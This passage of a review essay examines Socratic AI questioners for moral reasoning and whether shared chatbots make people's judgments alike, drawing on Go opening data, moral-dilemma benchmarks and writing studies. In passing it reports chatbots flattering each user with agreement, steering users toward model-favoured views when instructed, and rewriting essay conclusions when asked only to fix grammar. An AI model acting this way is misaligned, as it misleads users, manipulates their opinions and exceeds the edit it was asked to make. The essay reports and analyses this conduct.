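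Questions can also work better than explanations when an argument is plainly good or bad. In an experiment by Danry and colleagues, cited by Favero and colleagues, people spotted logically flawed statements more accurately when an AI phrased its feedback as questions. But they had the feedback in front of them, so the experiment measured their judgment with the AI's help. *Critical Inker* (2026), which presents another Socratic writing tool, cites evidence that talking to an AI reduces belief in misinformation at the time but doesn't make people better at recognizing it later.

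A mathematics tutor also has an advantage over a moral questioner because it knows where its questions should lead. If a student forgets to carry a digit, "What happens to the ten?" is a good question because it leads to the correct answer. A similarly leading question about loyalty to a friend imposes the questioner's view. A moral questioner can safely lead users to facts and to contradictions, but it has to let them decide how to weigh loyalty against honesty, so there it can't use the leading questions that help make tutors effective.

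The trials of Socratic AI give fairly good evidence that a few minutes of questions can make people consider other perspectives and discuss a disagreement better straight afterwards. Lara's more important claim was that people who practice answering such questions will later judge better without the assistant. That is still a prediction, because none of these trials gave people new moral cases to judge alone and compared them with a control group. In Enríquez's experiments, the effects didn't spread to other issues, which counts slightly against Lara's claim, but Lara had in mind an assistant that people would use for much longer.

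### Users who want an answer

Participants in an experiment answer an AI's questions because researchers pay them to, but an ordinary user can close the window or ask another chatbot for a verdict. The students studied by Zahra and colleagues had a reason to engage, because they got marks for using ChatGPT well as a partner. Yet of their 442 messages, 37 percent described the assignment and 22 percent asked for general improvements, while 12 percent raised deeper conceptual questions. The researchers conclude that students typically wanted ChatGPT to validate their work, not to discuss it.

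Favero and colleagues cite an analysis by Jansen and colleagues of more than 14,000 students, about half of whom made no revisions after an AI commented on their work. Arguing with an AI can also take more effort than writing alone. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who argued about politics with an AI rated their mental effort at 7.0 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.4 for those who did a writing task. That effort may make the exercise useful, but it also gives people a reason to avoid it.

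Institutions can partly solve this problem by building the questions into a procedure. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Washington, D.C., became the first American city to use deliberation.io, in a collaboration announced in July 2025. Residents who comment on a proposal there can answer questions about their reasons as part of the process.

### Keeping the AI to questions, and the questions fair

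Chatbots also tend to start giving answers when they are supposed to ask questions. Li and colleagues stress that they designed their AI to be neutral and non-directive, and that their results don't apply to commercial chatbots, which companies build to answer questions. They instructed it to respond to requests for facts by suggesting that participants look them up themselves. MAIKE uses a more elaborate safeguard. It drafts three replies to each message, and a separate step picks the one that best responds to the student and advances the question under discussion. It is also instructed not to supply answers or sample arguments.

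A "Socratic" chatbot instructed to ask questions may still give opinions, so trials should report how often it does. Otherwise, an improvement attributed to its questions might be due to its advice. Graders could read a random sample of its messages and count those that contain a verdict or a new argument.

A chatbot can follow such rules and still lead the user to a particular answer. *AI-driven formative assessment and adaptive learning in data-science education* (2025) suggests Socratic prompts for an ethics lesson. One asks students what would happen if a data scientist knowingly discarded conflicting data, then adds, "How might this affect the trust in their research?" The expected answer is obvious. A more open version would ask when, if ever, a scientist may leave out a measurement. Students would then have to distinguish between discarding data because an instrument was broken and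 discarding it because the result was inconvenient.

Even a fair question can be leading. Asking people to justify a view may suggest that it needs justifying, and this alone might make those with extreme positions moderate them slightly.

The order of the questions may matter too. Researchers could test this by asking two groups the same questions about the expense fraud, starting with the manager in one group and the friend in the other. If both groups noticed more of what mattered but reached opposite verdicts, the questions would have improved one part of their judgment while steering another.

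## Whether shared AI advisors make people judge alike

If many people consult the same few chatbots, they may all come to overlook the same things. When people's choices become less diverse because many of them draw on the same source, researchers call it homogenization. To measure it, they must compare how choices are spread across a group at one time, and professional Go has the best records for that.

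### Fewer corner sequences in Go

*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), by the same team that measured how much players' opening moves improved, counts how often Go professionals played each joseki, a corner sequence they know by heart. The data cover 52,507 games from 2003 to 2021. The team recorded the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where a fight began, and left out later corners because the stones already on the board affect them.

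Until 2017, the four most common sequences together made up between 8 and 13 percent of those played. After the first superhuman program became available, the share of the top four rose to as much as 37 percent. The new most common sequence, which had hardly ever been played before, soon accounted for 18.7 percent by itself.

The researchers also calculated a concentration index, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market:

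Concentration index = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Each p is one sequence's share of all the sequences played. If players used N sequences equally often, each share would be 1/N, and the index would be N × (1/N)², or 1/N. Among Go professionals, the index rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from about 200 equally popular sequences to 20.

Players still used more than 20 sequences. The index squares each sequence's share, so the most popular sequences get most of the weight. A sequence with a share of 18.7 percent adds 0.035 to the index, well over half of the new total. Even at the peak, sequences outside the top four made up 63 percent of play.

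The strongest players converged the most. In 2021, the top tenth of players chose one of the ten most common sequences 67 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think stronger players are better at working out why a program's unexplained suggestions are good. Top players may also study with AI for longer and have more to lose from a slightly inferior opening.

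The new sequences also came closer than the old ones to leaving both players with equal chances, which is what a joseki is supposed to do. Players spent less time on these sequences and more on later stages of the game, which they can't prepare at home.

### Why the first two moves hardly changed

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found only a modest and short-lived disruption. He studied 118,348 games between humans, played from 1600 to 2024, and mainly looked at the first two moves, Black's opening and White's reply. His measure of diversity gives rare choices more weight than the concentration index does:

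Effective number of openings = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The effective number of openings, like the inverse of the concentration index, equals N if players use N openings equally often. Go players have used 256 different pairs of first moves over the centuries, but eight pairs cover 90 percent of the games, and the effective number is about 11. When superhuman programs arrived, the diversity of first moves rose moderately. The rate at which players switched between openings peaked in 2018, then fell back to its pre-AlphaGo level.

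The two studies are compatible because they cover different moves. The first two stones usually go in separate corners, where programs trained without human games mostly choose the same points as people, so players had little to change. The programs' moves differed from people's once a fight started in a corner, and Choi and colleagues counted those moves. Beheim also found some narrowing when he followed games further. In one of the main opening families, players varied their first seven moves less than they had before AI.

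The 2018 peak is also easy to misread because the measure tracks how much the mix of openings changed from one year to the next. If everyone moved to a few favorites and stayed there, it would rise briefly and then return to normal, even though the lost variety had not come back.

Beheim's long record shows that Go players became more alike without AI. The diversity of first moves was at its lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It had been higher when players belonged to many small communities, before these merged into a few large ones. One trusted person could also eliminate a move. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, criticized the eighth move of a popular opening, and it soon disappeared from professional play although it had a respectable win rate. A program that every professional consults every day can have this effect on many moves at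 once.

### More novelty with less diversity

Professional games became more novel in the same years that their corner sequences became less diverse. Novelty is how much a game differs from past games, and diversity is how much players differ from one another. Since players can combine familiar corners into new whole-board positions, almost every game could be new even if everyone had memorized the same 20 sequences.

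The same could happen with moral views. Suppose chatbots persuaded most people within a year that a friend who steals should always get a week to confess. Compared with last year's opinions, this would look like a burst of new moral thinking, even though people would disagree with their neighbors less than before.

### What the players say

*A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026) reproduces interviews by the journalist Michelle Kim in which players describe the narrowing. Ke Jie, who lost to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017, said in 2021 that it was tiring and painful to see the same openings again and again. Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, says he learned Go as an art, but "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art."

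Other players gained from the change. Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest women in Go, says she had to give up intuitions built up over years. But when she analyzed top men's games with AI, she saw their mistakes and stopped thinking of them as invincible. Women had long been shut out of the circles where the best men trained, but now they can study with the same program. Sharing an AI program can therefore make players more alike while still letting more people compete at the top.

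Go players' moves are alike mostly in the opening, before there are too many possibilities to memorize. In a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League, players matched AI's choice in 28.5 percent of their moves, and Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, did so in 37.5 percent.

Preparation from a program can also fail suddenly. Shin said that the third move of the first game in his July 2026 match against KataGo took him completely by surprise and made all his preparation useless, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). If a whole profession prepares from one source, the same surprise may leave everyone unprepared.

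### Whether chatbots draw on fewer values than people

Moral advice can make people more alike only if it is more uniform than what they would otherwise think or hear. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared ten chatbots with users of a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers collected 1,618 dilemmas with an average of 32 human judgments each, and asked each chatbot for as many judgments of each dilemma as people had given.

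The models matched people well when nearly everyone on the forum agreed. When people were almost evenly split, models often repeated the same verdict, usually that the behavior was acceptable. In these cases, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from OpenAI's models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average.

The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 groups. The ten most common made up 82 percent of the models' mentions but only 35 percent of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22 percent of the models' mentions and less than 6 percent of people's. Nine of the top ten values were the same for both, so the models mostly used values that are also common among people and rarely included the others.

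The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. People had read the original posts, while the models read retellings by GPT-4o-mini, which may have left out details that bring less common values to mind. The models also had instructions to be concise. As in the kidney experiments, the human answers came from many people, while each model answered repeatedly.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) largely avoided these problems by giving people and more recent models the same short texts and instructions. Three people from a pool of five judged each of 500 cases, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, which come from competing companies. On average, a pair of these models gave the same verdict in 91 percent of cases, and a pair of people did so in 88 percent.

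The models agreed much more closely about reasons. For everyday cases, anyone who thought an act was wrong chose from ten principles, such as honesty, justice and avoiding harm. The researchers scored the overlap between two answers:

Overlap = principles both chose / principles at least one of them chose

If one person picks honesty and harm and another picks honesty and justice, they share one of the three reasons they named between them, an overlap of 0.33. The average overlap was 0.69 between models and 0.42 between people. Five annotators are too few to represent humanity, and these cases are simpler than most people's real dilemmas. But the result suggests that someone who asks three companies' chatbots for their reasons will hear less variety than someone who asks three people.

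*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared language models' ratings of 116 short scenarios with those of a representative sample of Americans. Most models gave more weight to care and fairness, relative to loyalty, authority and sanctity, than Americans did. Each company's larger and more capable models differed more from the human ratings than its smaller ones did. In the expense fraud case, advice from such a model might include too little about loyalty, the value that makes the case hard for the woman. If everyone at her company consulted it, they might all give loyalty less attention in their decisions.

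People in different countries also weigh moral considerations differently, and models mostly fail to reflect this. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) tested whether models' answers vary by country the way people's preferences do. The average score across 864 comparisons was 0.09, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

### Whether users become more alike

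Good evidence shows that AI makes people's writing more alike. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs about three political questions. An AI wrote another version from the person's notes, finished paragraph or rating of the proposal, which the person could then edit. More than 10,000 readers judged the paragraphs without knowing which were AI-assisted. On 22 of 29 traits, such as how confident the writer seemed, they rated the AI-assisted paragraphs as more alike than the human ones.

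But readers of those paragraphs thought AI-assisted writers held more extreme positions, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. So people can sound more alike without agreeing more.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found the opposite shift. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly chose 55 who could use a chatbot however they liked. The 27 who had it write much of the text took a neutral position 69 percent more often than people without access, and their essays were more similar to one another. The 28 who used it only for information or advice, or not at all, wrote essays about as varied as those of people without access. However, participants decided how much to rely on the chatbot, and those with no firm view may have been more willing to let it write for them.

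The two studies may have reached different results because Röttger and colleagues always told the AI the writer's position, so it could state that position more forcefully. In the other study, some of the heavy users asked for an essay without first giving an opinion, so the chatbot had to supply one. If this explanation is right, a chatbot will homogenize the views of undecided people more than those of people who have made up their minds, which matters for moral advice because people who ask for it are often undecided.

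A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids self-selection. They gave three models 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars, along with the expert feedback the students had received. When students revised their own essays, they made small changes in various directions. The models made larger changes that moved the essays in much the same direction. They sometimes changed an essay's conclusion even when asked only to correct the grammar. The researchers mapped the essays with software that places texts of similar meaning close together, but some of this movement may reflect style.

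None of this shows that users' private opinions converged. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI writing assistants steered users towards viewpoints the model favored. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral ratings of an act did so, but it did not change how severely they wanted to punish the act. A company that gave its chatbot such instructions could push millions of users in one direction at once, but ordinary chatbots don't have them.

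Sycophancy works against convergence. If a chatbot tells the woman that she is right to stay silent and tells her manager that he would be right to report the friend, they will disagree as much as before and be more confident. A less sycophantic advisor would be better for each user in many ways, but it might also make users' judgments more alike, because it would give them all the same honest opinion.

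### Better individuals and a worse majority

Psychologists and computer scientists worry about homogenization partly because groups can correct their members' mistakes. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) warn that if everyone relies on the same models, we may lose some of the diversity that makes groups intelligent. A simple calculation shows how this could happen even if the advisor judges better than its users do.

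Suppose 101 people vote on whether the woman should report her friend, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least 51 of them are right is:

P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, added up from k = 51 to k = 101

This comes to about 98 percent, where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. The majority is right much more often than any one voter because people make different mistakes, which mostly cancel out.

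If everyone now follows an advisor that is right 80 percent of the time, each person's accuracy rises from 60 to 80 percent. But they are then all right or all wrong together, so the majority makes the wrong decision in one case out of five instead of one in fifty.

People don't all have to obey the advisor for this to happen. The table shows what happens if each person follows it in some decisions and otherwise judges alone:

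| How often each person follows the advisor | Each person is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 98% |
| In 10% of decisions | 62% | 96% |
| In 25% of decisions | 65% | 83% |
| In 50% of decisions | 70% | 80% |
| Always | 80% | 80% |

The majority loses most of its advantage before individuals have gained much. When people follow the advisor a quarter of the time, each person is only five percentage points more accurate, but the majority is 15 points less accurate, because at that rate a mistake by the advisor changes just enough votes to decide the outcome. In Wolff's first study, people seem to have followed the AI in about one in ten decisions, which would reduce the group's accuracy only slightly.

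The example assumes that there is a right answer, which some philosophers deny for questions like how much loyalty a friend deserves. It also assumes that there are only two options, that everyone is equally reliable, and that the group decides by majority vote. The advisor in the example gives everyone the same answer, whereas real chatbots adapt to the user and may answer differently when asked again.

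The least realistic assumption is that people judge independently. They already share newspapers, teachers and prejudices, so a real majority would be right less than 98 percent of the time even without AI. A majority also amplifies whatever its members tend to believe. If a common prejudice leaves each person with only a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time, and following the advisor would be much more accurate.

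Few moral decisions are put to a vote, but people rely on one another to catch mistakes. Suppose the woman, her manager and the head of finance each ask the same chatbot about the fraud, and it doesn't mention that the friend might be covering for someone else. It may then not occur to any of them to check who else benefited.

### When convergence is progress

Defenders of shared advisors can reply that people should become more alike when they converge on a better view, such as the view that slavery is wrong. Go players gave up many old sequences because programs showed them better ones. Lee Sedol regrets the art that has been lost, but he said in September 2026 that Go has shown how quickly our abilities rise when we understand and learn from AI, as 장 (2026) reports in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*.

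This reply is right that diversity isn't always valuable. If one of two common opinions rests on a false belief about employment law, an advisor that corrects that belief reduces diversity and improves people's judgment. The same is true of any part of moral judgment that people can check.

When people can't check whether their judgments are right, they need another reason to think they are converging on the truth. Agreement is good evidence when people reached their views separately. Beheim gives an example from Go. Players took centuries to settle on their main openings, and tradition might have misled them. Then programs that had learned only by playing against themselves chose many of the same openings, which is strong evidence that humans had found good moves.

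Chatbots can't independently confirm our moral views, because they learned from what people wrote. If a user agrees with a chatbot and the chatbot agrees with other chatbots, they may all be repeating one widespread opinion. If people then write down what chatbots told them and developers train new models on it, that opinion will look even better supported than it is.

A mistaken consensus is also hard for the people who share it to notice. After Go Seigen condemned that eighth move, professionals stopped playing it, so they produced no further games that might have proved him wrong. Players can now check his verdict with KataGo, but people who abandon a moral view have no such program and depend on somebody still being able to argue for it well. This is a reason to worry more about losing variety in people's reasons than in their verdicts. If everyone agrees that the friend should confess,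 but for different reasons, some of them will probably notice when those reasons don't fit the next case.

### Asking several advisors

Consulting more than one advisor helps only if the advisors make different mistakes. In the example above, suppose three advisors are each right 80 percent of the time and make independent mistakes. If each person follows one of them at random, the majority is right whenever at least two advisors are, which happens about 90 percent of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 80 percent. Machidon and colleagues found that chatbots give similar reasons, which suggests that their mistakes overlap a good deal.

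Russo and colleagues collected verdicts from a panel of several models instead of asking one model repeatedly. The panel's verdicts still differed from people's by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 23 for the best single model. On the most divisive dilemmas, the difference was about 30 points. Combining different chatbots therefore added very little of the missing variety.

Giving the advisors different jobs may work better. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, had 247 people write two short essays each, alone, with Claude or ChatGPT, or with both in different roles. For argumentative essays, one assistant raised counterarguments and the other checked logic and evidence. The researchers then measured how similar the ideas in different people's essays were, on a scale where 1 means identical:

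| Help with the essay | Similarity of ideas |
|---|---|
| None | 0.735 |
| One assistant | 0.748 |
| Two assistants with different roles | 0.737 |

Using one assistant made people's ideas more alike, while using two left them about as varied as the ideas of people writing alone. This is encouraging, but the differences are tiny, and the difference between using one assistant and using two could be due to chance. The experiment also can't show whether the second model or the division of roles helped. People with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused, so many users might not choose this arrangement.

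The researchers measured essays written with AI available, so the results don't show how varied people's ideas would be without it. They tested unaided performance in another experiment, on mathematics. People who practiced with a tutor and two simulated classmates who made mistakes later solved 65 percent of problems alone, compared with 59 percent after practice with only the tutor. That difference could easily be due to chance too.

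### Advice that shows rival views

A single chatbot can also give more varied answers. Russo and colleagues counted which values people mention for each kind of dilemma, drew a few of these values at random, and told the model to judge by them. Repeating this many times reduced the average difference between models and people from 22 percentage points to 8. The ten most common values made up 51 percent of the models' mentions, down from 82 percent. The values seem to have come from the same Reddit comments that the models had to match, so the method might do worse with people from another community.

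But random values would make the advice arbitrary for an individual. The woman might hear on Monday that she should report her friend, and on Tuesday that she shouldn't. The method would keep a society's opinions diverse by giving different people different advice for no good reason. Russo and colleagues recognize that users often see only one reply, and suggest that it set out several moral perspectives. This would resemble the several AI mentors that Volkman and Gabriels proposed.

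An answer with several perspectives leaves the choice to the user, but someone still has to decide which perspectives to include. If every user sees the same three, people may choose differently among them but still all overlook a fourth. Nobody appears to have tested whether such answers keep a group's moral judgments more diverse than a single recommendation does.

Telling a model to respect the user's view may not be enough to prevent it from distorting that view. Röttger and colleagues added an instruction to preserve the writer's position, but readers still found the AI-assisted paragraphs more extreme. Training a separate model to pick the least distorting of several drafts helped, but users liked the results less, so a company that competes for users has little reason to do this voluntarily. Warning people about the distortion didn't make them edit the AI's text more or choose it less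 often.

An easier remedy is for people to write down their verdicts before opening a chatbot. If the members of a hospital ethics committee did this, their mistakes would be as independent as they were without chatbots, and they could still use the chatbot afterwards to check facts and look for people they had overlooked. If it disagreed with most of them, they would have two separate opinions to compare instead of one they had all taken from the chatbot.
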